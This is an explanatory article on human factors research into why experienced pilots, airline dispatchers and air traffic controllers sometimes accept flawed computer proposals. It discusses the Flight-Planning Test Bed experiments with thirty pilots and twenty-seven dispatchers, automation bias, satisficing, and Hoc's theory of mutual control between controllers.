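# Why expert pilots and air traffic controllers accept machine proposals they know are poor

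## How pilots and controllers work with machine proposals

Some of the computers that airline pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers use propose a complete solution, such as a new route around a storm, an airport to divert to, or a turn that keeps two aircraft apart. A person decides whether to accept, change or refuse such a machine proposal. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, have found that experienced operators sometimes accept a poor proposal, meaning one clearly worse than an available alternative by the operators' own criteria, such as safety margin, fuel or time. The flaw could involve something within their expertise, such as how far to trust a weather forecast.

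Accepting a computer's proposal is often reasonable, so acceptance alone does not show that a pilot or controller was careless. Whether they were careless depends on what the job demanded at the time.

### Changing a route in flight

A flight plan sets the route and the altitudes for each part of a flight. The route runs between named points on the map, called navigational fixes, mostly along the jet routes that join them. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) report in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* that crews rarely fly the plan exactly as filed. Storms may move differently from the forecast, congestion may keep an aircraft lower than planned, a runway may close, or a passenger may fall ill.

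The crew can then change its altitude, speed, route or destination. Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the limits on these changes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. Some limits are absolute, since an aircraft cannot land on a runway that is too short or fly without fuel. Others can be relaxed on request. In their example, a controller may let a westbound crew use an altitude over the United States reserved for eastbound flights when there is no eastbound traffic.

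The choices also affect each other. A climb out of turbulence may put the aircraft into a stronger headwind. A detour burns fuel, which limits where the crew can go later. In the United States, *Fuel supply* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a domestic airline flight to leave with enough fuel to reach its destination, then fly to the most distant alternate airport if it needs one, and then fly for another 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption. A route that avoids all rough air can therefore be the worse route if it leaves the crew with fewer places to land.

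Smith, McCoy and colleagues admit that it is unclear how human planners weigh safety, fuel, time and comfort against one another. Two competent captains may disagree about how much extra fuel to burn to stay farther from a storm, so a proposal is not poor merely because another pilot would have chosen differently.

When the destination itself is in doubt, the crew has more to work through. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI support for pilots' decisions, lists the questions a crew faces in a diversion: what the situation is and what they need, which airports are nearby and what conditions are like there, and what they would do if this or that happened. The last question is easy to skip when a computer has already suggested an airport.

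The crew shares the decision with a dispatcher and a controller. At a US airline, the dispatcher and the captain plan the flight together, and under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* they sign the release only if both believe that the aircraft can make the flight safely. According to a legal interpretation by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2010), the dispatcher monitors the flight after take-off, passes on safety information, and cancels or replans the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks that it cannot continue as planned. In an emergency, the captain makes the final decision. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must tell the captain, find out what the captain decides and record it, and may declare an emergency independently only if the captain cannot be reached. The controller has to approve the new route because other aircraft are using the same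 airspace.

Each party has information that the others lack. Smith, Layton and McCoy, who had analysed the work of five airline crews in a simulator, point out in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that only the flight crew has access to what they see through the window and hear from other aircraft and from controllers. The computer more easily retrieves or processes other kinds of information. The practical argument for leaving the decision to a person is that the crew may know about something the program has no data on, such as a particular cloud.

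### Finding and resolving a conflict

Controllers solve a different problem and usually have less time to do it. En-route controllers with radar generally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict exists when two or more aircraft are on course to pass closer than the required separation.

Suppose two airliners are flying level at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at right angles, each at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 40 miles from the crossing point and the other 44. They are almost 60 miles apart, so nothing looks alarming yet. But in a little over five minutes, the first will be 2 miles past the crossing point and the second 2 miles short of it, about 2.8 miles apart. To see this in advance, the controller has to compare altitudes, project both tracks forward and estimate the gap, and do the same for the other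 aircraft in the sector.

Then the controller chooses which aircraft to move, and how. A descent of 1,000 feet restores separation quickly, but it uses more fuel and may bring the aircraft close to traffic on the level below. Turning the second aircraft behind the first adds distance, and the controller must remember to turn it back. Slowing it down disturbs the flight least but opens the gap slowly, so it helps only when the controller has seen the problem early. The controller gives the instruction by radio or data link, then checks that the crew carries it out.

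A computer that considered only this pair of aircraft could propose a turn that resolves their conflict but sends the second airliner towards a third. A controller who had the whole sector in mind would see why this was a poor proposal.

Two controllers often share a sector. The radar controller instructs the aircraft, while the planning controller anticipates problems and coordinates with other sectors. Each also notices and corrects the other's mistakes, a practice the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc called mutual control.

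### What a computer can contribute

Computer help in these jobs ranges from a picture of the weather to an action that a person can only stop. Five forms cover most of the range:

- Showing data. A weather radar display shows the crew where the heavy rain is and leaves the planning to them.
- Evaluating the person's plan. Layton and colleagues built an experimental program, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, in which a pilot could draw a route by clicking from fix to fix on a map. The computer filled in recommended altitudes, arrival time and remaining fuel.
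- Listing options. The flight-management computer on Airbus airliners has a page that lists the closest airports, with the distance to each.
- Proposing one solution. In another version of the Test Bed, the computer put a new route on the map as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.
- Acting unless vetoed. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, can engage when the pilot stops responding, select an airport and land there, unless someone on board cancels it.

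The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a finer scale of this kind, with ten steps, in 1978. Such scales don't show whether the pilot starts thinking about the problem before or after the machine proposes a solution. A third version of the Test Bed also produced complete routes, but only on request. The pilot set the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept and named a destination, and the computer returned the shortest route within those limits. He therefore had to decide how much rough air to accept before he could ask for a route. The automatic version used preset criteria (no turbulence, no precipitation, the original destination) and displayed its route before the pilot had looked at anything. The two versions could produce the same route after very different amounts of thinking by the pilot.

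There is a good case for having the computer search for routes, because the number of possible routes around a storm is very large. Layton and colleagues report that pilots who had to draw every route themselves frequently chose ones that took more time and fuel with no offsetting benefit. If a designer withholds proposals to keep pilots busy, they will choose worse routes on ordinary days.

### Complacency, automation bias and satisficing

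The standard review of complacency is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. By their definition, complacency occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and performance observably suffers as a result. Typically the person misses a malfunction or notices it late. Critics of the term have focused on the definition's need for a standard of how much checking is enough.

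Automation bias is the use of a machine's advice in place of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey take the idea from earlier work by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who distinguished two errors that it leads to. An operator makes an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error by acting on advice that is wrong. In the example of the two crossing airliners, the controller makes an omission error if the conflict-detection program does not flag them and the controller, relying on it, never looks for the conflict and so misses it. If the program flags them and proposes the turn towards the third aircraft, the controller makes a commission error by issuing that turn. A controller who does this knows that there is a conflict, is trying to resolve it, and may even have looked at the third aircraft without giving it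 enough weight.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with watching the machine. They found both tendencies in experts as well as novices. They also found that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. So a captain who has the experience to judge a storm may still not use it to judge a machine's proposal.

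Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of missing and wrong advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant, and a control group did so without a decision aid. For the others, the aid worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Losing the advice slowed participants down and made them somewhat less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the first effect to complacency and the second to automation bias. This division is neater than Parasuraman and Manzey's, in which automation bias covers both omission and commission errors.

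The comparison matters here because a poor machine proposal is wrong advice. But the experiment took place in a simulated plant and concerned the first failure after an unbroken run of correct answers. While it gives a reason to expect trouble in the cockpit and the control room, it can't be used to estimate how much.

Pilots and controllers sometimes accept a proposal they know is not the best because searching for a better one takes time and effort. Herbert Simon introduced the word satisficing in the 1950s for taking a solution that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Smith, McCoy and Orasanu (2001), in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System*, describe the same pressure on designers of large systems, who want globally optimal solutions but face the cognitive complexity of working them out. A captain who checks that a proposed detour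 stays clear of the storm, arrives with ample fuel and adds only four minutes has little reason to spend ten minutes looking for a route that adds three.

Satisficing goes wrong when the test for "good enough" leaves out something that matters. Suppose the captain accepts a route because the fuel and turbulence figures look fine, but the route is clear of the storm only if the storm moves exactly as forecast. To an observer, this looks the same as the sensible case, because in both the captain checks the proposal briefly and accepts it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what the captain looked at, what the captain knew about forecasts, and whether there was time to think.

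### The expert as safeguard

Computer aids tend to be brittle, meaning that they fail in situations their designers did not foresee or model. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) gives four causes. The designer may be unable to anticipate every scenario, may knowingly use an oversimplified model to save money or time or because the technology allows nothing better, may misjudge how the system will behave in some situation, or may implement the design incorrectly. The Test Bed used an oversimplified model that treated weather forecasts as certain, so it could send an aircraft along a route that was safe only if the forecast came true.

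The usual remedy, which Smith et al. call a "safety valve", is to have a person use their expertise to make the final decision. This seems sound, since pilots know that forecasts are uncertain and should catch what the program misses by ignoring that uncertainty.

This safeguard works only if pilots still judge well after seeing the proposal. If a program proposes a poor route on one flight in a hundred and captains reject nine out of ten of these, one poor route gets through per thousand flights. If seeing the proposal first makes captains less critical, so that they reject only half, five get through. A designer who estimated the captains' performance from how well they plan without the program would then expect only a fifth of the poor routes that actually get through. These numbers are invented, but Smith et al. report from tests with 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers that a recommendation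 that comes early in a person's own evaluation can change how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives.

Experts are there to reject bad proposals, yet they sometimes accept one even when they have the knowledge needed to reject it. More training in meteorology would not obviously help, since the pilots already knew that storms stray from their forecasts. These failures also don't mean that designers should make people do more of the work by hand. Layton and colleagues call the principle of avoiding excessive automation to keep people involved "too simplistic", because people who plan for themselves make errors too. One of their pilots chose a poor route that he had drawn himself.

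Pilots sometimes have good reason to follow a machine against their own judgement, and those cases are not part of this puzzle. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and commands the crew to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Procedures require pilots to obey promptly, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is because the systems on two aircraft coordinate their commands, one up and one down, with well under a minute to spare. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while its TCAS was commanding a climb. The other crew obeyed its own TCAS and also descended, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

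A pilot who obeys such a command despite doubts is following a rule that regulators adopted because there is no time to weigh alternatives. By contrast, a captain considering a proposed detour around a storm usually has several minutes, a dispatcher to consult and full authority to refuse.

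## The flight-planning experiments with pilots and dispatchers

Layton and colleagues tested this kind of decision with thirty airline pilots, who faced a storm ahead and had full authority to refuse the computer's route. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the Flight-Planning Test Bed. The sketching group could only draw routes, and the on-request group could also ask the computer for one. The automatic group had both tools, and a computer-proposed route was already on the map when each case opened.

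The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Smith and colleagues give a range of 1,200 to 28,000 hours in a longer account of the same study. Neither flying experience nor familiarity with computers was apparently related to a pilot's performance. With ten pilots per group, only a strong relation would have shown up, but the result does not support the hope that senior captains resist poor proposals better than junior ones.

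Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. After the training, an experimenter read out a short scenario and asked the pilot to decide what the aircraft should do. The experimenter also told pilots in the automatic group that the computer had suggested the orange route on the map, and that they could accept it, keep the original plan or develop their own.

According to *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), an interim report on the project, the pilots thought aloud in front of a video camera while the program logged every action and its time. Afterwards each pilot went back over the cases and evaluated the full range of possible solutions, including those he had not explored while planning. The researchers learned only from these debriefings that some pilots thought another route was better than the one they had chosen.

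The Test Bed showed the weather at only two times, the present and one hour ahead. One screen showed a map of the storms and the routes. The other listed each leg of a route with its altitude, its fuel and, by default, a one-word summary of the worst turbulence on that leg. A pilot could see at a glance that a leg would be rough, but no display showed how far the forecast might be wrong.

All thirty pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group, in the order sketching, on-request, automatic. A pilot counts as having explored a direction if he put an actual route on the screen.

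| Case | Proposal in the automatic version | Chose that route or direction | Explored more than one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | North of the storm, close to it | 2 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm | 6 / 9 / 10 | 8 / 5 / 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms | 1 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 / 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm | 5 / 5 / 7 | 6 / 5 / 9 |

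Only in Case 3 was the automatic proposal a poor one.

### From Cheyenne to San Antonio

Case 3 begins on a summer afternoon, two minutes after take-off from Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a flight to San Antonio, roughly 750 nautical miles to the south-east. Thunderstorms with tops from 28,000 to 43,000 feet are scattered over a large area between the two cities. A storm that reaches 43,000 feet is directly on the planned route, and the aircraft can climb no higher than 33,000 feet. The pilot therefore has to go round it to the west or the east, and both routes have problems.

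The program returned an eastern route when a pilot asked for no turbulence and no precipitation, and a western route when he allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. The automatic version used the stricter limits, so pilots using it saw the eastern route first.

That route ran between two large, severe thunderstorms and extremely close to a forecast intense cell. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. The program did not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues built the case from real weather data to find out whether pilots would still apply their own knowledge of forecasts after seeing the proposal.

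Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, compared with three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group. According to Smith and McCoy, the four in the automatic group concluded at the debriefing that the route was a very poor choice.

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. So at least three of the four who took the proposed eastern route had put an alternative on the screen before they chose.

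The pilot whom Layton and colleagues label A9 was one of the four. Before looking at any weather, he compared the machine's route with the original plan on arrival time, fuel and turbulence. Then he compared the two on weather and drew a western route of his own, which turned off at Amarillo towards Roswell, New Mexico. He found that this route passed through moderate turbulence, forecast up to 29,000 feet, for the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the eastern one. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western route.

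Two other pilots found moderate turbulence on western routes and dealt with it differently. C8, in the on-request group, had asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, so he too first received the eastern route. He drew a western route, found moderate turbulence on a leg across west Texas and raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He then re-examined the eastern route, tried a second western variant and spent considerable time on the weather trends. He chose his first western route but said he might have to change it as the weather developed.

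S1, in the sketching group, settled on a route much farther west. He also tried a different altitude to get out of the turbulence, but went back to the original altitude after comparing the fuel figures. The detour burned more fuel. He noted that Albuquerque, El Paso and Dallas were available if he had to land elsewhere.

C8 and S1 treated the turbulence as a drawback to reduce or put up with on an otherwise good route, while A9 saw it as a reason to drop the route. His aircraft could fly at 33,000 feet, above the top of the forecast turbulence, so a climb might have removed his objection. Layton and colleagues don't mention him checking whether it would.

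### Dropping one route and keeping the other

Several pilots in the automatic group went through the same sequence as A9. They noted the computer's eastern route and then generated a western one, either by drawing it or by relaxing the limits and asking the computer. They rejected the western route because they saw moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They could think of no other plausible route, so they accepted the computer's original proposal.

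Layton and colleagues see two processes in this. The pilot rejects a route on a single criterion, when he should weigh it as a whole against the alternative. He then accepts the machine's route by default. The think-aloud recordings contain no sign that these pilots considered how uncertain the weather around the eastern route was. They had examined the western route for faults and found one, but they never examined the eastern route as closely.

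The psychologist Amos Tversky had described the first process in 1972 as elimination by aspects. A person choosing among several options discards every option that fails one criterion, then moves to the next criterion, and stops when one option remains. This saves much effort, and it often gives a good result if the most important criterion comes first. It can go badly wrong when a minor criterion comes first, because the person may discard the best option before reaching the criterion on which it excels. If A9 had started with the distance between each route and the nearest severe storm, he would probably have discarded the eastern route and put up with the turbulence.

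The Test Bed made the turbulence criterion especially easy to apply. The eastern route came from a search that excluded forecast turbulence, so a pilot who checked it for turbulence was bound to find none. The western route's fault appeared on the screen as a word, but to find the eastern route's fault, a pilot had to imagine the two storms somewhere other than where the map showed them. Rechecking for turbulence, however carefully, would not have led him to do that.

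Pilots can make the same mistake without a machine proposal. S6, in the sketching group, received no route from the computer but still chose the eastern one. He built his route one leg at a time. At Pueblo, Colorado, he chose Amarillo over Tucumcari, New Mexico, because it was farther from a storm. From Amarillo he considered three continuations and picked Wichita Falls, which put him on the path between the two severe storms. Each step was sensible on its own, but he never went back to compare the eastern and western routes. In the debriefing, he said that the western route was clearly preferable.

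S6 also looked at the wrong map. He had zoomed in on the area around Denver with the one-hour forecast on the screen, which showed storms just south of Pueblo where the current weather map showed none. Pueblo is only about 170 nautical miles from Cheyenne, so he would have passed it well before the hour was up. Some other pilots made the same mistake and seemed unaware of whether they were looking at the current weather or the forecast.

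The other nine sketching pilots did not all plan well. One went east around the entire storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the more reasonable western route needed. Two others each made six attempts at a route before settling on one. Making pilots draw their own routes kept most of them off the poor eastern route, but it took them a lot of work.

### What the proposals did in the other cases

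In Case 1, the flight had just left the Portland area for Northbrook, near Chicago, and a solid line of thunderstorms lay across its path. All thirty pilots went north of the storm, but they differed in how close they flew to it. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm's forecast position. Only two of the sketching pilots chose that route, and six chose one that stayed farther north.

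Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one point on the map. At Dupree, South Dakota, a pilot could start turning towards the destination by way of Sioux Falls or stay north by way of Redwood Falls, Minnesota. A sketching pilot had to choose the next leg himself, so he zoomed in and saw that the line from Dupree to Sioux Falls passed close to the forecast storm. This made him wonder about the forecast. One pilot said aloud that the storm system might move farther north, and another wanted to see how much farther north he could go.

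Eighteen of the twenty pilots in the other two groups looked at the computer's finished route on the map of the whole country, judged that it cleared the storm and accepted it. Half of the automatic group never displayed the jet routes. They had no next leg to choose, so they had no reason to enlarge the part of the map where the doubt would have arisen. They knew as much about thunderstorms as the sketching pilots did, but approving a complete route did not bring that knowledge to mind.

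The computer's route in Case 1 was reasonable, and Layton and colleagues do not criticise those who took it. They found a change in how pilots think, which happened to do no harm in this case because the forecast left enough room. Before the experiment, they had predicted in general terms that pilots who received proposals would think less about uncertainty, but they had not seen that this applied to Case 1. They remark that, as designers, they had made the same mistake as the pilots in the automatic group.

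In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the machine's help was clearly useful. Pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or south. The southern storm looked smaller, which made that side attractive, but the aircraft would have a headwind there and a tailwind to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, on routes that used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nine of the on-request pilots and all ten of the automatic group went north.

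Three of the sketching pilots had not opened the wind display, and Layton and colleagues blame much of the trouble on this. But only three of the ten on-request pilots had opened it, and nine of the ten still chose the better direction. They benefited from the program's calculation without necessarily knowing why north was better. A good aid should make this possible, but the same habit fails in Case 3 because the program's calculation left out something that pilots knew.

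Exploring both directions did not guarantee a good choice in Case 2. Eight of the ten sketching pilots drew routes on both sides of the storm, and four went south, so at least two must have drawn a northern route and still chosen a southern one. The program gave them time and fuel figures for every route they drew, but it is hard to find an efficient route by hand among so many possible ones. A pilot who has drawn a mediocre northern route may reasonably conclude that north is no better.

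Case 4 involved a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans and an isolated storm drifting slowly north-east near Dallas. Going north of the storm was three minutes quicker and saved 368 pounds of fuel, about 2 per cent, but it broke a rule pilots commonly follow of passing a thunderstorm on its upwind side. Seventeen of the thirty went north, ten went south, and three kept the original route but flew higher to pass over the storm.

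Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other two groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Layton and colleagues suggest that the proposal mattered less in this case because there were far fewer possible routes to search. A familiar rule also gave pilots a reason to reject the machine's route. A7, in the automatic group, drew a southern route, gathered more weather information and went south. C8, who had twice received a northern route from the computer, still considered the uncertainty in the forecast and also went south.

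Ten pilots went south and seventeen went north, and neither choice can be called wrong. One pilot told the researchers that south took three minutes longer "but that stuff's moving to the north". Others preferred to save the time. Researchers can identify a poor proposal in an experiment only where the pilots agree on what is better, as they largely did in Case 3.

### Why "overreliance" is too shallow a label

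Layton and colleagues argue that over-reliance on the computer, the obvious explanation for Case 3, is "too shallow" to account for what pilots in the automatic group did or to guide a designer.

Their first objection is factual: nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group were not overreliant, if overreliance means accepting a recommendation blindly. In Case 3, all thirty pilots opened the radar display, and the automatic group consulted the wind and jet-route displays about as often as the sketching group did. Counting how often these pilots checked the weather would therefore have revealed little cause for concern.

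The label also covers two different events. In Case 1, the pilots with computer-generated routes hardly considered alternatives. They saw a complete route on a small-scale map and approved it. In Case 3, the automatic group considered alternatives more widely than any other group, but rejected them for a poor reason and accepted the proposal. Making pilots look at an enlarged map might prevent the first event, but it would do little about the second, where pilots need help weighing turbulence against the danger of being caught between storms.

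S6 did all the planning himself and still chose the eastern route, which suggests that the usual remedies for overreliance, warning pilots against trusting the computer or giving them more of the planning, may not be enough. Layton and colleagues want designers to work out, for each scenario, what a particular display will lead a particular user to look at and think about. This reasoning led them to suggest that the computer offer several routes at once.

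Still, there is some justification for the label "reliance". After A9 discarded the western route, he could have kept looking, tried a different altitude, or re-examined the eastern route more skeptically. Instead he took the machine's route by default, which gave it some credit it had not earned. Layton and colleagues themselves discuss the result under the heading "Overreliance". They are best read as asking for more detail about how the reliance comes about, and their argument does not rule out that the pilots gave the computer undue weight.

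Their detailed account has limits too. It depends on what pilots said while planning, and people do not say everything they think. A pilot who silently considered the chance that the storms would merge, and judged it small, would leave the same recording as one who never considered it. The debriefings make this less likely for the four in the automatic group, since they later called their choice very poor. The evidence for Case 1 is firmer because the program logged which maps the pilots opened. Layton and colleagues also say only that "several" pilots in the automatic group followed the sequence from turbulence to rejection to default.

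### How much weight the numbers can bear

In their longer account, Smith and colleagues claim that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. This figure compares four pilots in the automatic group with one in the sketching group. If one more sketching pilot had gone east, the ratio would have been only two to one.

Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for four out of ten against one out of ten. If the version of the program made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about three of every ten such experiments. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of the automatic version to about 60 points against it.

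This is weak evidence for an effect, but it is not evidence against one, because the study was far too small to detect even a large difference reliably. If automatic proposals raised the rate of poor choices from 10 to 40 per cent, an experiment with ten pilots per group would reach significance at the 5 per cent level only about 15 per cent of the time.

The results are even weaker evidence about timing. Three pilots in the on-request group took the eastern route, one fewer than in the automatic group, so Case 3 cannot show that unrequested proposals do more damage than requested ones. Together, the two groups made seven poor choices out of twenty, against one out of ten in the sketching group, with a p-value of about 0.21. The on-request pilots also differed in which route they saw first. One who was willing to accept light turbulence and light rain would have received the western route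 and might never have seen the eastern one.

The early and final counts for the on-request group also differ. In December 1991, Smith and McCoy reported that none of the nine on-request pilots analysed so far had taken the eastern route. In the final group of ten, three took it. The one additional pilot can account for at most one of these three poor choices, so the researchers must have reclassified at least two earlier routes or changed the groups in some other way. Layton and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. The count for the automatic group was four out of ten in both reports.

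The evidence from Case 1 is much stronger. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as nine of ten against two of ten (Fisher p-value of about 0.005), and the pilots' remarks and the maps they opened suggest the same cause. Layton and colleagues also found a statistically significant difference in exploration in this case, since four sketching pilots explored more than one direction and none of the other twenty did. Together, these results establish fairly well that a complete route from the computer changed how these pilots planned. The evidence that this change leads to poor choices when the proposal is poor comes mainly from a handful of pilots in Case 3.

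The fixed order of the cases also makes Case 3 harder to interpret. Pilots who used the computer's routes had already received two good ones before Case 3. They may have learned to expect good routes, as people do when an aid works perfectly for several trials and then fails. If Case 3 had come first, fewer of them might have accepted the eastern route. But an airline crew would normally have seen many more than two good proposals before a poor one, so the fixed order may make the experiment more realistic.

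In other ways the experiment was less like a real flight. Each pilot decided alone at a desktop computer, with no first officer or dispatcher to question the route, and the case ended when he announced his decision. In a real flight, a pilot who had accepted a poor plan would have watched the storms on his own radar as he approached and could have turned away if the gap began to close, although turning away late might have used a lot of fuel.

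Layton and colleagues regard the Test Bed as a success overall. In Cases 1, 2 and 4, every route the pilots chose with any version was acceptable. The pilots also liked it. One wished that his airline had such a program in operations and said, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." An airline that tested the automatic version on ordinary storms and asked its pilots what they thought would have had good reason to buy it.

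### The dispatchers

Dispatchers plan routes on the ground, so a desktop computer is closer to their normal working conditions than to a pilot's. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. They had planned to test thirty, ten on each version. They wanted to know when computer-generated routes influence a dispatcher's planning, for better or worse, and how the dispatcher's thinking changes. They also asked how well dispatchers recognise that a flight needs a new route and how well they find one.

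Smith et al. discussed the studies of the 27 dispatchers and the 30 pilots together in their 1997 paper on brittleness. They concluded that how well an expert works as a "safety valve" depends heavily on the computer's role, because an early recommendation can affect how a person assesses the situation as well as how they compare alternatives.

The part about assessing the situation goes further than the account of A9, who misjudged the alternatives. Case 1 shows how a route already on the map can narrow a pilot's assessment. A pilot who starts with an empty map asks where a storm might go, while one who starts with a route asks whether the route clears the storm. The pilot can answer that narrower question correctly without ever asking where the storm might go.

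US rules for planning a flight rely on both the captain and the dispatcher being satisfied with the route, and a captain who doubts a route can ask the dispatcher. But if dispatchers are open to this influence too, their opinion may not be independent. The dispatcher's computer may have proposed the same route, and the dispatcher may have approved it by checking that the line clears the storm. Layton and colleagues suggest in their 1994 paper that crews could look at routes proposed by dispatchers, and dispatchers at routes proposed by crews, to guard against errors in evaluation. That safeguard is stronger if one of the two has thought about the weather before seeing the machine's route.

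The publications from this project provide less evidence than they appear to, because they draw on the same pilot experiment. This is true of the 1991 interim report, the longer NASA account, the 1992 conference paper *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning* (Layton, Smith and colleagues), the 1994 paper and the 1997 paper. The only new participants are the dispatchers. Their results make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to pilots, but they used the same program on the same four cases. Something about the storms between Cheyenne and San Antonio, or about the way the Test Bed displayed turbulence, could have made the eastern route unusually tempting to both groups.

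## Air traffic controllers and the weakening of mutual control

The pilots in the flight-planning experiments each judged a route alone. Controllers who share a sector already check each other's work, so a computer that proposes solutions is added to an existing partnership. Jean-Michel Hoc developed a theory of how such partnerships work. He and engineers at the University of Valenciennes applied it to simulator experiments in which a computer took over some of the conflicts between aircraft that controllers would otherwise have resolved.

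### Interference and the common frame of reference

Hoc defines two agents, human or machine, as cooperating when their goals can interfere with each other and each agent tries to manage that interference to make the other's work or the common task easier. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, quote this definition with Hoc's caveat that its symmetry "can be only partly satisfied". For example, a controller can plan around a conflict-solving program, but the program may have no data on the controller's plan.

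Interference can be harmful or helpful. *The role of intervening variables in driver–ACC cooperation*, a study of adaptive cruise control, describes a harmful case. The car ahead brakes suddenly and the device brakes too gently to avoid a collision, so the driver has to take over.

The recordings that Lemoine Pacaux (1998) analysed in *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes*, a doctoral thesis co-directed by Hoc, include an example of mutual control between two controllers. A radar controller was surprised to find a British Airways flight entering the sector at 33,000 feet and asked the planning controller who had changed its level. The planning controller offered to put it back to 35,000 feet. *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, which applies Hoc's framework to cars, classes mutual control as positive interference and "mutual conflict" as negative.

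Hoc distinguishes three levels at which partners manage interference. At the level of action, they deal with a clash as it arises, as the two controllers did over the British Airways flight. At the level of planning, they agree on what the problems are and how to handle them, so that fewer clashes arise. At the level of models, which is the slowest to develop, each partner learns what the other does well, what the other tends to miss, and how far to rely on them.

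Planning together depends on what Hoc calls the common frame of reference, the partners' shared understanding of the situation. Debernard and colleagues list its contents as information, problems, strategies, solutions and commands. In one of their recordings, a controller tells a colleague to look at two aircraft, which adds a problem to the shared picture. Ten seconds later, the colleague says to turn one behind the other, which adds a strategy. If either controller then turned the wrong aircraft, the other would probably notice, because the turn would not fit the strategy.

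The researchers studied cooperation between people to specify what a machine partner would need. For *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, they observed two radar controllers managing heavy traffic together in one simulated sector. Debernard and colleagues describe an experiment with six teams, each with one planning controller and two radar controllers. Each radar controller could instruct only their assigned aircraft, so the two had to cooperate on the same conflicts.

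The radar controllers volunteered information in 58 per cent of their coded exchanges and requested it in only 15 per cent. One team that shared its picture early had very few disagreements when resolving the conflicts. Another said little at first and began to deal with its problems only in the third of five five-minute periods. Its disagreements came up when the aircraft were already close to conflict. These two examples are not a statistical result, but they show why a shared plan matters for safety, since partners without one discover their disagreements when they have the least time to discuss them.

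### Negotiation, acceptance and imposition

Debernard and colleagues distinguish three ways of settling a disagreement. In negotiation, the partners explain their reasons until one of them changes their mind or they change the shared plan. In acceptance, one partner adopts the other's view without that discussion. In imposition, one partner's view prevails because that partner insists on it. Negotiation takes the most thought and discussion. According to Debernard and colleagues, people choose acceptance when negotiation would take too much effort or when they want to make their partner's work easier.

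A controller can accept a plan without agreeing that it is the best one. Suppose the planning controller suggests turning an aircraft that the radar controller would rather slow down. If both plans are safe and six other aircraft need attention, the radar controller may turn it, because slowing it down isn't enough of an improvement to justify the time a discussion would take.

The six teams settled 58 per cent of their disagreements by imposition, 23 per cent by negotiation and 19 per cent by acceptance. Imposition mainly concerned facts, problems, particular solutions and their execution. Even under pressure, controllers found time to negotiate, mainly about strategy (75 per cent), the general plan for a conflict before anyone has worked out the angle and time of a turn.

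This kind of argument is hard to have with a computer. Two controllers can explain themselves in a few words because each can fill in the rest, but a program needs the reason in explicit, operational terms. In 2009, Debernard and colleagues judged it very difficult to build a machine that could really negotiate with people.

A controller who disagrees with such a machine can accept its solution or impose their own. Imposing their own means working out a solution, issuing the instructions and watching the result, which is the work the machine was there to take over. This takes little effort when traffic is light, but accepting becomes more attractive as traffic builds up. A controller may then accept a solution they would have argued with if a colleague had suggested it. In both cases, the controller misses an exchange of reasons that might have led to a better plan than either side started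 with.

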